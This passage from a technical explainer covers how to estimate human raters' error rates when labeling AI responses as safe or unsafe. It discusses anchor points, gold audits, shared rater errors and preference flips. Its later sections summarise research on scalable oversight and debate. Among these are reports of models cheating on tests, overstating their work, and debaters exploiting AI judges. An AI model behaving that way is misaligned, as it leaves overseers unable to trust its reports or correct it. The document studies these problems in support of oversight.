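At an anchor for label i, every term except one is zero, and the sum is T_ij. The formula uses the same matrix for every item, which *Beyond Images* (2022) describes as the usual assumption.

### Reading the matrix off a classifier

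Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, turned this result into a procedure:

1. Train a neural network on the raters' labels, so that it gives the probability of each reported label for any item.
2. For each label, find the item for which the network gives that label the highest probability.
3. Treat this item as an anchor, and copy the network's probabilities for it into that label's row of the matrix.

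The second step can also search items that nobody has labeled, and a larger pool gave better estimates. The search works as long as raters flag unsafe responses more often than safe ones, because r(x) then rises with q(x), and the response they are most likely to flag is also the most likely to be unsafe. *Dual T* points out that researchers had proved this only for two labels. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, derived a limit on the procedure's error for any number of labels. Their result requires that raters give each label more often to items that truly have it than to items of any other class.

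The highest prediction may be a fluke, so Patrini and colleagues usually took the item at the 97th percentile instead. This is risky when a label is rare. Among 100,000 responses, the one at the 97th percentile ranks about 3,000th. If 5,000 of the responses are unsafe, that one may well be unsafe. If only 1,000 are, it is almost certainly safe. Raters would then flag such a response 4% of the time, and treating it as unsafe would give an estimated miss rate of 96%. The percentile rule performed very poorly on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in which each of 100 classes makes up 1%, so the researchers went back to the highest prediction there.

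To test the procedure, they took datasets with correct labels and changed some at random, at rates they knew. In the case most like a safety audit, they used film reviews with two labels, positive and negative, and flipped 5% of one and 40% of the other. They then measured how accurate a second classifier became when its training allowed for the errors, using either the estimated matrix or the true one:

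| | No correction | Estimated matrix | True matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, simple network | 58.1% | 73.0% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 71.4% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| Handwritten digits, 60% of labels changed for five of the digits | 53.0% | 64.9% | 97.3% |

The estimated error rates worked nearly as well as the true ones in one case and far worse in another. The digits show what happens when raters give a label mostly to the wrong items. There, 60% of the 2s had the label 7, but only 40% of the 7s did, so the images most likely to have that label were 2s.

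### Why the raters' labels may not be enough

A dataset may have no anchors. Suppose that even the most suspicious kind of response in the running example is only 90% likely to be unsafe, because the text leaves some doubt about what the user wanted. Raters flag 63.4% of these responses. A developer who treats them as anchors will conclude that raters miss 36.6% of unsafe responses instead of 30%. Collecting more judgments won't correct this, because both explanations predict exactly the same labels:

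| | Truth | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 36.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that the most suspicious responses are unsafe | 90% | 100% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 5.6% |
| Reported unsafe | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The matrix is therefore not identifiable from the raters' labels without a further assumption, such as that anchors exist. The labels do set upper limits on the error rates. If raters flag some kind of response 63.4% of the time, their miss rate can't be above 36.6%. Their false-alarm rate can't be higher than the lowest rate at which they flag any kind of response. So if errors depend only on the true label, false anchors lead the developer to overestimate the raters' error rates.

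Even this limit disappears if error rates can differ between items. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) explains that different probabilities for an item's true label can then fit the same reported labels, each with a different matrix of error rates.

With several labels, a false anchor distorts its whole row. The estimated row is a mixture of the true rows, weighted by the probability that the supposed anchor belongs to each class. Small distortions can matter when two classes are almost equally probable. In a five-class example from the same paper, changing two entries by a total of 2% of the matrix moved an item's most probable class from the fourth to the third.

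The estimates will also be wrong if the network's probabilities are wrong. Neural networks can memorize their training labels and then give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If the true chance of a flag at an unsafe anchor is 70% but the network gives 95%, the estimated miss rate is 5% instead of 30%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) found that this overconfidence is significantly worse when networks predict error-prone labels than when they predict correct ones. A network that predicts raters' labels has to learn both which responses are unsafe and how often raters err. Because the errors are largely random, the network easily fits chance errors as if they were patterns.

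A developer can check the network for overconfidence without gold labels. If the network gives each of a group of held-out responses a 70% chance of being flagged, raters should have flagged about 70% of them. But this check covers groups of responses, while the procedure relies on the prediction for a single response. De Juan and colleagues point out that predictions at single points can improve very slowly with more data. For a function of 10 features with only basic smoothness, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary percentage.

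### Replacing predicted probabilities with counts

*Dual T* reduces the harm from overconfidence by adding an intermediate label, the network's own best guess for each response. It estimates two simpler matrices and multiplies them. The first gives the chance of each intermediate label given the true label, and comes from the network's probabilities at the anchors. The second gives the chance of each reported label given the intermediate label, which the developer finds by counting.

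Suppose the overconfident network gives a 95% chance of "unsafe" at the unsafe anchor. Raters flagged 68% of the responses that the network considers unsafe and 5% of the rest. Then:

1 − m = 0.95 × 0.68 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.65

The estimated miss rate is 35%, much closer to the true 30% than the 5% read directly from the network. But the method assumes that once we know the network's guess, knowing the true label doesn't help predict what a rater will report. This is false whenever the network groups safe and unsafe responses together. The method also fails if raters miss more than half of the unsafe responses, because a network that predicts the raters' labels accurately will then never guess "unsafe".

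De Juan and colleagues use the network only to rank responses. The developer trains it on half of the data, ranks the other half by how likely a flag is, and counts the raters' labels in the top group. In the running example, that group could be the top 500 of 50,000 responses. If all 500 are truly unsafe, raters should have flagged about 350, which gives a miss rate of 30% with a margin of about 4 points. If 25 of them are safe, the estimate rises to about 33%.

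A larger group reduces the random error but includes more responses with a different true label. The researchers suggest plotting the flagged share against the size of the group. The share usually fluctuates while the group is small, settles near the true rate as it grows, then drops when it includes too many responses from other classes. The best group is the largest one before the drop.

In tests on letters and handwritten digits, this method's error kept falling as the dataset grew, while the anchor procedure's error levelled off. The formal guarantee is much weaker. For a group of 500 with a cut-off chosen from the same data, it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, so the experiments are the main reason to trust the method at this scale.

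The researchers acknowledge that the method may struggle with rare classes. If only 0.1% of the responses in the running example were unsafe, the second half of the data would contain 50 unsafe responses. A top group of 500 would then include at least 450 safe ones, so the estimated miss rate would be 89% or more. A smaller group would avoid this but would give a less precise estimate.

### Assuming something other than anchors

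Counting makes the estimates steadier, but it still requires some responses that are almost certainly unsafe. Other methods try to do without them.

*T-revision*, from the 2019 paper on anchor points, starts with the matrix estimated from the surest items and adjusts it while training the final classifier. A label counts for less in training if the model's predictions suggest it is a mistake. The researchers reason that a better matrix should lower the estimated error on the true labels, so they adjust the matrix and the classifier together to reduce that error. They check the result on held-out reported labels, but this can't distinguish between the two explanations in the table above, because both predict the same labels. The method therefore relies on a plausible rule of thumb, with no proof that it will find the right matrix.

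*Volume minimization* does come with a proof, given in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Suppose raters can answer "safe", "borderline" or "unsafe". Each response's three reported-label probabilities can be plotted as a point inside a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the matrix. Anchors would lie exactly at the corners. Without them, many triangles fit around the points, and the method picks the smallest. It trains the classifier and the matrix together, with a penalty on the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which measures the triangle's size.

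The smallest triangle is the right one if the responses are varied enough. Roughly, for each label there must be responses that clearly do not have it, even if it is uncertain which of the other labels applies. This is a weaker requirement than having responses that clearly have each label.

The advantage disappears when there are only two labels, since a response that is clearly not safe is clearly unsafe. The determinant of a two-label matrix is 1 − m − f, or Youden's J, so minimizing it means choosing the highest error rates that fit the data. In the example without anchors, the method would give 36.6%, as the anchor procedure does. To benefit from volume minimization, a developer would have to collect judgments with at least three labels.

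Li and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, which has pictures of 10 kinds of animals and vehicles. They either replaced half of the labels with random others or changed 45% of each class's labels to one particular wrong class. They also repeated the tests after removing the 10% of images in each class that were most likely to be anchors. The table gives the accuracy of the final classifier:

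| Method | 50% random errors | Same, likely anchors removed | 45% changed to one wrong class | Same, likely anchors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surest items | 74.8% | 70.0% | 77.4% | 53.9% |
| T-revision | 80.0% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 54.0% |
| Dual T | 82.5% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Volume minimization | 83.4% | 82.4% | 88.5% | 84.5% |

Removing likely anchors did the most damage to the methods that rely on them. But the data had 10 classes and artificial errors that depended only on the true class, as all four methods assume. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with real labeling errors, volume minimization had a much smaller lead, with 72.4% accuracy against 69.9% for the surest-items method. In their own tests on that dataset, Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from 50,000 images that had both a checked label and an original one, without using anchors.

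Another group of methods assumes that very similar items have the same true label. *AQuA* (2023), a tool for testing methods that detect labeling errors, lists nearest neighbors alongside anchor points as a way to estimate the matrix. If a response and its two nearest neighbors are all unsafe or all safe, their three judgments, one per response, can be treated as three judgments of the same response. The equations for three raters from the previous section then apply. In the running example, raters would flag all three responses in about 1.7% of such groups.

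This assumption is doubtful for safety judgments, because a small change in wording can make a safe response unsafe. A warning never to mix two cleaning products closely resembles instructions for mixing them. If one rater correctly passes the warning and another correctly flags the instructions, the method may count the difference as an error. Similar responses can also mislead different raters in the same way, which causes the method to overestimate their accuracy.

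*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) presents CANOLA, a method that trains a model on a subset of items whose labels appear correct and uses it to estimate the true labels of the rest. This requires choosing the subset instead of finding anchor points. If the subset is mostly easy items, the model may learn little about the hard ones.

### Gold Loss Correction

A small set of gold labels removes the need for anchors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their method *Gold Loss Correction*. As before, the developer first trains a classifier on the raters' labels. Then, for each true label, the developer averages the classifier's predictions over all gold items with that label:

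Estimated T_ij = average predicted probability of reported label j, over gold items whose true label is i

Suppose experts have identified 50 unsafe responses, 30 blatant and 20 disguised, and the classifier has learned that raters flag 90% of the blatant kind and 40% of the disguised kind. The average flag rate is (30 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4) / 50 = 0.70, so the miss rate is 30%. Neither kind has that miss rate on its own, but the estimate is right overall because the gold items represent both kinds in their natural proportions, whereas an anchor would represent only the blatant kind.

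The method assumes that a rater's answer depends only on the item's content, with no further influence from its true label. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this assumption holds if the content determines the true label. In practice, the classifier must also detect the differences that matter.

A simpler method is to count how raters labeled the same gold items, as in an ordinary audit. Counting needs no classifier, but each rater's answer adds randomness. With 50 unsafe gold items, its standard error is 6.5 percentage points. If the classifier's predictions are perfect, Gold Loss Correction has a standard error of 3.5 points, because only the mix of blatant and disguised responses varies from sample to sample. Counting would need about 175 unsafe gold items to do as well.

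Real classifiers make mistakes, and these can bias the estimate. Suppose the classifier can't tell the 2,000 disguised responses from the 95,000 safe ones. Raters flagged 800 + 3,800 = 4,600 of these 97,000 responses, so the classifier predicts a 4.7% chance of a flag for every one of them, including the disguised ones. Then:

Estimated miss rate = 1 − (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.047) = 44%

More gold labels would not correct this, but counting would still give 30% on average. An audit covers only items that raters have judged, so counting is the safer default. Gold Loss Correction is most useful when the gold items have no rater labels, for example because experts built a test set that raters never saw. It can also help when there are very few gold items and the classifier predicts raters' answers well on held-out responses, including the hard ones.

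Hendrycks and colleagues' gold items had no rater labels, so they did not compare their method with counting those labels. They tested a confusingly named method, "Confusion Matrix", which counts the classifier's best guesses on the gold items. These counts are badly biased. If raters flag every kind of unsafe response 70% of the time, an accurate classifier's best guess for these responses will always be "unsafe", and the counted miss rate will be zero instead of 30%.

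In their main experiments, the researchers changed between 0% and 100% of the labels and gave each method gold labels for a small share of the data. On film reviews, the final classifier was wrong 22.0% of the time on average with Gold Loss Correction, 35.9% with the anchor procedure and 35.0% with no correction. This comparison favors Gold Loss Correction because more than half of the labels were wrong in many of the tests, and no method can then determine which label is which without gold labels.

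In another experiment, a deliberately weak image classifier labeled CIFAR-10 and got only 40% of the labels right. Its mistakes were closer to human error because they depended on the image as well as the true class. With gold labels for 1% of the images, Gold Loss Correction lowered the final error rate only from 28.3% to 26.9%. With gold labels for 10%, it lowered the rate from 25.9% to 19.2%.

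### Are there anchors for safety judgments?

Most of these experiments used pictures of objects or strongly worded film reviews, which offer plenty of clear cases of every class. Safety datasets are messier, and in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how far developers can trust the labels in several of them, including Jigsaw Civil Comments. They warn that a model trained on unsafe conversations labelled "safe" may become harmful.

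Some safety judgments are certain. Working instructions for a nerve agent are unsafe under any sensible policy, and a recipe for lentil soup is safe. But raters find these cases easy too, so anchors lead to underestimated error rates, as control items with certain answers do. In the running example, blatant anchors would give an estimated miss rate of 10% instead of 30%. The false alarm rate would also be underestimated, because almost nobody flags a soup recipe, while many raters might flag a doctor's explanation of an overdose.

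The procedure tends to pick the easiest cases because the network is trained on the raters' judgments. The responses with the highest predicted probability of being flagged are the kind that raters flag most reliably, while those with the lowest may be unsafe. If raters nearly always pass politely worded instructions for fraud, the procedure could pick one of these as its "safe" anchor.

The estimated error rate is too high when anchors are doubtful and too low when they are blatant. A developer who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't use the estimate as an upper or lower limit. Experts could confirm in a few minutes that 20 anchors are unsafe, but that wouldn't make them typical of unsafe items. To get typical items, the developer needs gold labels for a random or properly weighted sample, and can then count the raters' errors directly.

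Anchors are still useful alongside an audit. If raters miss 10% of the blatant responses and the audit finds a 30% miss rate overall, the raters are probably paying attention but having trouble with disguised harm, so better guidance on such cases might help. If both rates are 30%, carelessness or a misunderstanding of the policy is more likely. The developer can also recalculate the anchor estimate for every new batch without the experts' help. A sudden rise in misses on blatant responses would be a good reason to bring the next audit forward.

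## Errors that depend on the item or are shared by raters

The Dawid–Skene model and the anchor-point methods usually assume that a rater's chance of error depends only on whether the response is truly safe or unsafe. When raters tend to miss the same unsafe responses, comparing the raters with one another makes them all look more accurate than they are.

### Flaws that every rater misses

Suppose that 1,250 of the 5,000 unsafe responses in the running example are so subtle that no rater ever flags them. Each rater misses about 7% of the other 3,750, or 250 responses, so the miss rate is still 1,500/5,000 = 30%. Raters still flag 4% of safe responses and report 7.3% unsafe. If three raters judge every response, the developer gets these estimates:

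| | Truth | Overlap among three raters | Obvious anchor points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The subtly unsafe responses get almost the same votes as safe ones, so the Dawid–Skene model classifies them as safe. Its estimated miss rate is correct for the 3,750 easier unsafe responses but leaves out the subtle ones. Using anchor points has the same problem, because it estimates the miss rate from obviously unsafe responses, and raters flag 93% of those.

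The model's fit does not reveal the problem. With three raters, the model matches the votes exactly. A fourth rater normally makes a test possible, but here the fitted model would predict how many responses get each number of flags, from zero to four, to within about 10 out of 100,000.

Experts can find the problem by checking responses that all three raters passed. About 1.5% of these are unsafe, while the model predicts 1 in 75,000. If experts check 200 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe response. Estimating the number of subtle responses to within 250 takes far more work, because experts would have to check about 6,500. Both tasks require experts who can recognize the flaw.

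Even partly shared errors can distort the estimate. In the earlier version of the example, raters missed 10% of 3,000 blatant responses and 60% of 2,000 disguised ones. Estimating the miss rate from the overlap among three raters would then give 15%, half the true rate.

Raters can share false alarms too. Suppose half of the 3,800 false alarms come from 1,900 harmless but alarming responses that everyone flags, and that misses are independent. Estimates from the overlap would then give a false-alarm rate of 2.2% instead of 4% and a miss rate of 17% instead of 30%. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that when tests' errors are generally positively correlated, both error rates look lower than they are. The study found no convincing evidence of such correlations among its genetic tests, so independence is sometimes a fair assumption,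 but it is harder to defend for raters who read the same text under the same policy.

### When the model outvotes the expert

One way to use an expert is to add them to the model as a fourth rater. Suppose the expert flags all 5,000 unsafe responses and nothing else. On the 1,250 subtle ones, the other three raters all disagree with the expert, so the model counts all 1,250 correct flags as false alarms.

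In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests on 500 people. Four of the tests worked in a similar way and tended to miss the same infections. The fifth test's errors were independent of theirs, and it gave a correct negative result for 99% of uninfected people. A model that ignored the shared misses underestimated this rate, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. Treating the fifth test as a perfect gold standard was even worse because that test missed about a third of infections.

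Fixing reliable expert labels as the truth and letting the model infer the rest doesn't solve the problem either. With expert labels for a random 1,000 responses, the estimated miss rate in the example would still be about 7%, because the votes on the other 99,000 responses outweigh those labels. With 20,000 expert labels, it would be about 16%. Simply counting the raters' errors on the audited responses gives 30% on average with either number of labels.

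Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, are more optimistic about combining the two. They simulated tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and concluded that gold results for even 20% of people "can drastically improve estimation". But their simulated tests did not share errors as completely as the raters in this example, and some estimates of sensitivity were still off by up to 10 percentage points in small samples. A developer who uses such a model should compare its estimate of the miss rate with the rate counted directly in a random audit, and trust the audit's figure if the gap is too large to be chance.

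### Letting difficulty vary

An analyst can build shared errors into the model, but this adds unknowns. Three raters provide seven independent shares, and the basic model already uses all of them. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that after adding terms for shared errors, the data may not contain enough information for a unique estimate. The analyst also has to decide which raters share errors, and on which items.

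Han and colleagues do this through the difficulty of each item. In their fullest model, the probability that a rater judges an item correctly is:

P(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−δ(α − β)))

Here α is the rater's skill, with separate values for safe and unsafe items, and β is the item's difficulty. Each item also has a chance λ of being guessed correctly and a value δ for how sharply it separates skilled raters from unskilled ones. Without guessing, and with δ = 1, a rater with a skill of 2 on unsafe items catches 88% of them at difficulty 0, 27% at difficulty 3, and 2% at difficulty 6.

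They fitted 18 versions of the model to the five dentists' X-ray ratings, used each version to generate artificial ratings, and compared these with the real ones. Only three versions passed the checks on both the number of positive ratings per dentist and the number per X-ray, and all three include X-ray difficulty. The Dawid–Skene model, which treats errors as independent, produced more X-rays with split ratings than the real data contain. On a second dataset, in which crowdworkers judged pairs of sentences, no version reproduced the votes per item well.

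A model that fits better can still give the wrong miss rate. When only three people have judged a response, their votes provide little information about its difficulty, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of difficulty. The estimated number of unsafe responses that nobody flags is extrapolated from that assumption.

Koukounari and colleagues compared three models: one with independent errors, one in which people vary smoothly in how easy they are to diagnose, and one in which some people always get correct results. All three fitted real data from 220 adults in Ghana about equally well. In simulations with 250 people, no gold results and a true prevalence of 8%, even the kind of model that had generated the data could be far off, estimating a prevalence of 12% in one run and 38% in another. Different models also tended to give similar estimates in this setting, so the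 similarity was not evidence that the estimates were right. Lacking gold results did much more harm than using the wrong model.

### Theodon

Instead of inferring difficulty from the votes, a developer can use outside information about each item. Theodon, Meta's successor to CLARA, uses a classifier's score s, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the item is to break the rules. Its prevalence and error rates are all curves that depend on the score. In the notation used here, reviewer a flags an item with this probability:

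P(flag, given s) = π(s) × [1 − m_a(s)] + [1 − π(s)] × f_a(s)

This is the usual formula for the reported share, applied at each score. To keep the curves smooth, Nguyen and colleagues give π(s), 1 − m_a(s) and 1 − f_a(s) each an underlying function g(s), and convert it to a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(s)))

Each g comes from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves in which the values at two scores s and s′ have this covariance:

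K(s, s′) = α² × exp(−(s − s′)² / (2ρ²))

Here α sets how far the curve can move from its average, and ρ sets how quickly it can change. The researchers expect ρ to be around 0.1. At that value, points 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.61 and points 0.3 apart have almost none, so a reviewer's record at a score of 0.60 helps predict the curve at 0.65 but not at 0.95.

Meta also uses the score to oversample likely violations, and stores the sampling weights. Theodon estimates the three curves from the reviewers' labels, and Meta aggregates the prevalence curve to estimate how common violations are.

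Nguyen and colleagues tested Theodon on simulated data with 5,000 items, 10 reviewers and three labels per item, using score distributions and prevalence curves from two real applications at Meta. Theodon and a simpler version with logistic curves outperformed models with constant error rates. The two had similar average errors, but Theodon's intervals contained the true values much more often.

They also used two public datasets with known answers, one of sentences from film reviews and one of songs sorted by genre. The table shows how well three of the models identified the true labels from up to three judgments per item. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

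| Model | Sentences | Songs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prevalence and error rates | 0.928 | 0.772 |
| Prevalence varies with the score | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Prevalence and error rates both vary (Theodon) | 0.965 | 0.862 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting prevalence vary. Also letting the error rates vary adds about half a point on the sentences and one point on the songs. That may not be worth the extra complexity to a developer who only wants better labels, but the curves are the main benefit for one who wants to know where raters fail. For example, the annotator with the most labels in the sentence data correctly identified more of the positive sentences as the score rose, but also wrongly marked more negative ones as positive.

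Theodon assumes that reviewers err independently given the true label and the classifier's score. If the classifier gave the blatant and disguised responses in the running example clearly different scores, the model could recover their separate miss rates of 10% and 60%, whereas Dawid–Skene gives a single rate of 15%. The model still could not identify the 1,250 subtle responses. Even if the classifier scored them highly, every reviewer would pass them, so the model would treat them as harmless responses that the classifier had scored too high.

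### Separate error rates for each kind of response

A simpler approach is to audit several groups of responses and estimate a transition matrix for each. Suppose raters miss 20% of unsafe responses in English and 60% of those in other languages, and a quarter of unsafe responses are in other languages. The overall miss rate is then 30%. If the next model gives half of its unsafe responses in other languages, the miss rate will rise to 40% even though the raters haven't changed. A developer can predict this rise from separate matrices but not from a single one.

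Estimating separate rates for English and other languages takes more audits. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points, it takes 62 unsafe English responses and 93 in other languages, compared with 81 for a single rate. Unsafe responses in other languages make up only 1.25% of all responses, so finding 93 in a random sample would take about 7,400 checks, compared with 1,620 for a single rate. Sampling English and other languages separately would reduce the total to about 2,800 checks if a fifth of all responses are in other languages.

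Finer divisions quickly require too large a sample. Eight harm categories in five languages make 40 groups, which would need about 3,240 unsafe responses at 81 each. Nguyen and colleagues encountered this problem when they divided their most active annotator's labels by score. The lowest group had no positive sentences from which to calculate sensitivity, and the highest had so few negative ones that the interval for specificity was practically useless. One remedy is to fit smooth curves. Another is to treat the groups as related and pull the estimates for small groups toward the average, as with raters who have judged few control items. A third, which Han and colleagues suggest but do not test, is to predict an item's difficulty from its known features, which could include its language, length or topic.

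The developer must be able to assign a response to a group without knowing whether it is unsafe. This is easy for groups based on language or length. It is harder for harm category, because if raters choose a category only when they flag a response, the unsafe responses they miss have no category. The developer can group responses by the topic of the user's request instead.

### How training makes error rates stale

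So far the set of responses has been fixed. Training a model on raters' judgments changes its responses, and the unsafe ones that remain tend to be the kind that raters miss.

Suppose training removes four-fifths of the 3,750 easier unsafe responses and has no effect on the 1,250 subtle ones. Or suppose that it makes those 3,000 responses subtle instead of safe. The raters are exactly as good as before:

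| | Easier unsafe | Subtle unsafe | Miss rate | Reported unsafe | Corrected with old rates | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,750 | 1,250 | 30% | 7.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3,000 become safe | 750 | 1,250 | 65% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 become subtle | 750 | 4,250 | 86% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

In the second row, training has made the model much safer, though less so than the corrected figure suggests, while in the third it has not made the model any safer. The raters' reports are nearly the same in both cases, so only a new audit can distinguish them. It is unclear how closely real training resembles the third row, because bugs in the training setup undermine the best-known experiments on the question.

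In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. Developers may use such systems to produce the evidence that the next model is safe to deploy. The researchers argue that this evidence could be badly misleading even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone, because many of the tasks lack clear criteria for success and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Training the systems for human approval would then concentrate the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

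Shared errors probably cause further problems when someone combines the evidence. AI systems with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's mistakes, and human reviewers share biases. Suppose ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Even if each paper stated its own uncertainty correctly, a reader who treated their errors as independent could be far too confident that the model is safe.

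Scientists make such mistakes too, and usually correct them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research can't rely on this, because the failed experiment could be the deployment of a dangerous model. Their argument is about what could happen, and little measurement supports it so far. They cite cases of current models cheating on tests or overstating their work, but acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. To measure the problem, they propose using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, so that the experts' judgments provide gold labels for identifying the non-experts' errors. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a set of research papers and another team try to find them.

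### Oversight that tolerates some errors

If some human errors will always go undetected, a developer could try to design oversight that works despite them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to do this for *debate*, a method in which one AI system, Alice, argues that a claim is true, another, Bob, tries to refute it, and a human judges. The theory treats people as an *oracle* that answers small questions along the way. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a computation too large to carry out in full. If people are systematically biased, even the full computation may give an unsafe answer, and so may debate.

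The proposal assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. When both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every such choice.

Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. He wins if Alice's argument depends on three particular answers, because he can replace all three, but if any one of 150 answers would establish her claim, he can't replace them all.

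Bob can't write out a list covering every possible question, so a copy of Bob, frozen at the start of the debate, acts as the list. For any question, the protocol queries the copy to find out whether it would reject the human answer. It also tests the copy on questions drawn from μ, to check that it doesn't reject too many human answers. Irving notes that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

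The choice of μ matters a great deal because trained debaters might steer people toward the questions they get wrong. Even if people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, they would be wrong at least half the time in a debate where half the questions came from that 1%. Experiments with AI judges suggest that this concern is realistic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

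In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known right answers. Irving replied that for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give better answers, which provides some information about ε if μ is known. Otherwise, he suggested, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly, though he said this option "isn't amazing".

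The first reply amounts to an audit. If experts check 300 answers drawn at random from μ and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, experts would have to check 3,000 answers and again find no errors. But the audit measures only how often people differ from better-resourced people, and the two groups may share errors. The second reply finds the largest ε the system can tolerate, but the true error rate may be larger.

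Wei Dai also doubted that many important claims have robust enough arguments. If only a tiny share of all possible questions bears on a claim, Bob can replace every relevant answer. Irving's replies did not address this. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that a single fraction is too crude to describe human error, because tired people make fairly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones. The protocol covers manipulation in principle, since Bob can choose the worst possible set of errors, but only while their total stays below ε.

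*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a later theoretical paper, makes a similar assumption. It calls a computation robust if changing a small fraction of the human answers never changes the result. For such computations, the paper constructs *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful system that it doesn't trust. The paper's justification for requiring robustness is that human judgment is error-prone, so a result that depends on a few answers isn't very meaningful. Robustness is a sensible requirement for the computation, but a developer still needs evidence that people's errors are rare enough on the questions it asks.

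## Errors in choosing between two responses

Much human feedback compares two responses. These comparisons need separate treatment because neither response is by definition the "unsafe" one, so it isn't obvious what counts as a miss or a false alarm.

### Giving errors a direction

Suppose raters in the running example are also asked to pick the safer response in each of 2,000 pairs, where one response is always clearly safer. They pick the less safe one in 330 pairs, or 16.5%. Choosing the response that is clearly worse according to the gold label is called a *flip*.

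Developers usually decide at random which response appears first, so sorting the flips by position reveals nothing about the raters' judgment of safety. Sorting them by length does:

| The safer response is | Pairs | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% |
| Shown second | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% |
| The longer one | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
| The shorter one | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% |

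The last two figures are *attribute-conditional error rates*, and they serve the same purpose as the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Raters choose the longer response in 925 + 255 = 1,180 pairs, or 59%, although it is the safer one in only half of them. The attribute here is length, but it could equally be confidence, warmth or agreement with the user.

Position matters if the order of the responses isn't random. If raters favor the response they read first, and the developer always puts the new model's response first, the new model will look better than it is.

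### Near-ties and flips

Under the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, the chance p that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 98% |

With a gap of 0.2, about 45 of every 100 raters should choose the lower-scoring response. The model predicts a split vote on such a *near-tie*, so the split doesn't mean that anyone was careless. These choices can make up a large share of a dataset. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 choices went against the order of the true scores because of this randomness alone.

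To allow for flips, an analyst can add a chance ε that the recorded choice is the opposite of the one the rater's preference would have produced. The chance that the data show A as the winner is then:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, use this formula and note that ε must be below one half. At one half, q is 50% whatever the raters prefer. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a more general version with two flip rates that can each vary from pair to pair.

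### What choices alone cannot show

Suppose 70% of raters choose A over B. Several explanations fit equally well:

| Flip rate | Share who would choose A without flips | Share who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |

More votes on this pair won't reveal the flip rate, but adding a third response might. Suppose 70% of raters choose A over B and 70% choose B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring A to C are the product of the odds for those two pairs. Without flips, that gives 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, so 84% should choose A over C. With a 25% flip rate, the underlying odds are 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, but only 74% should choose A because some choices are flipped.

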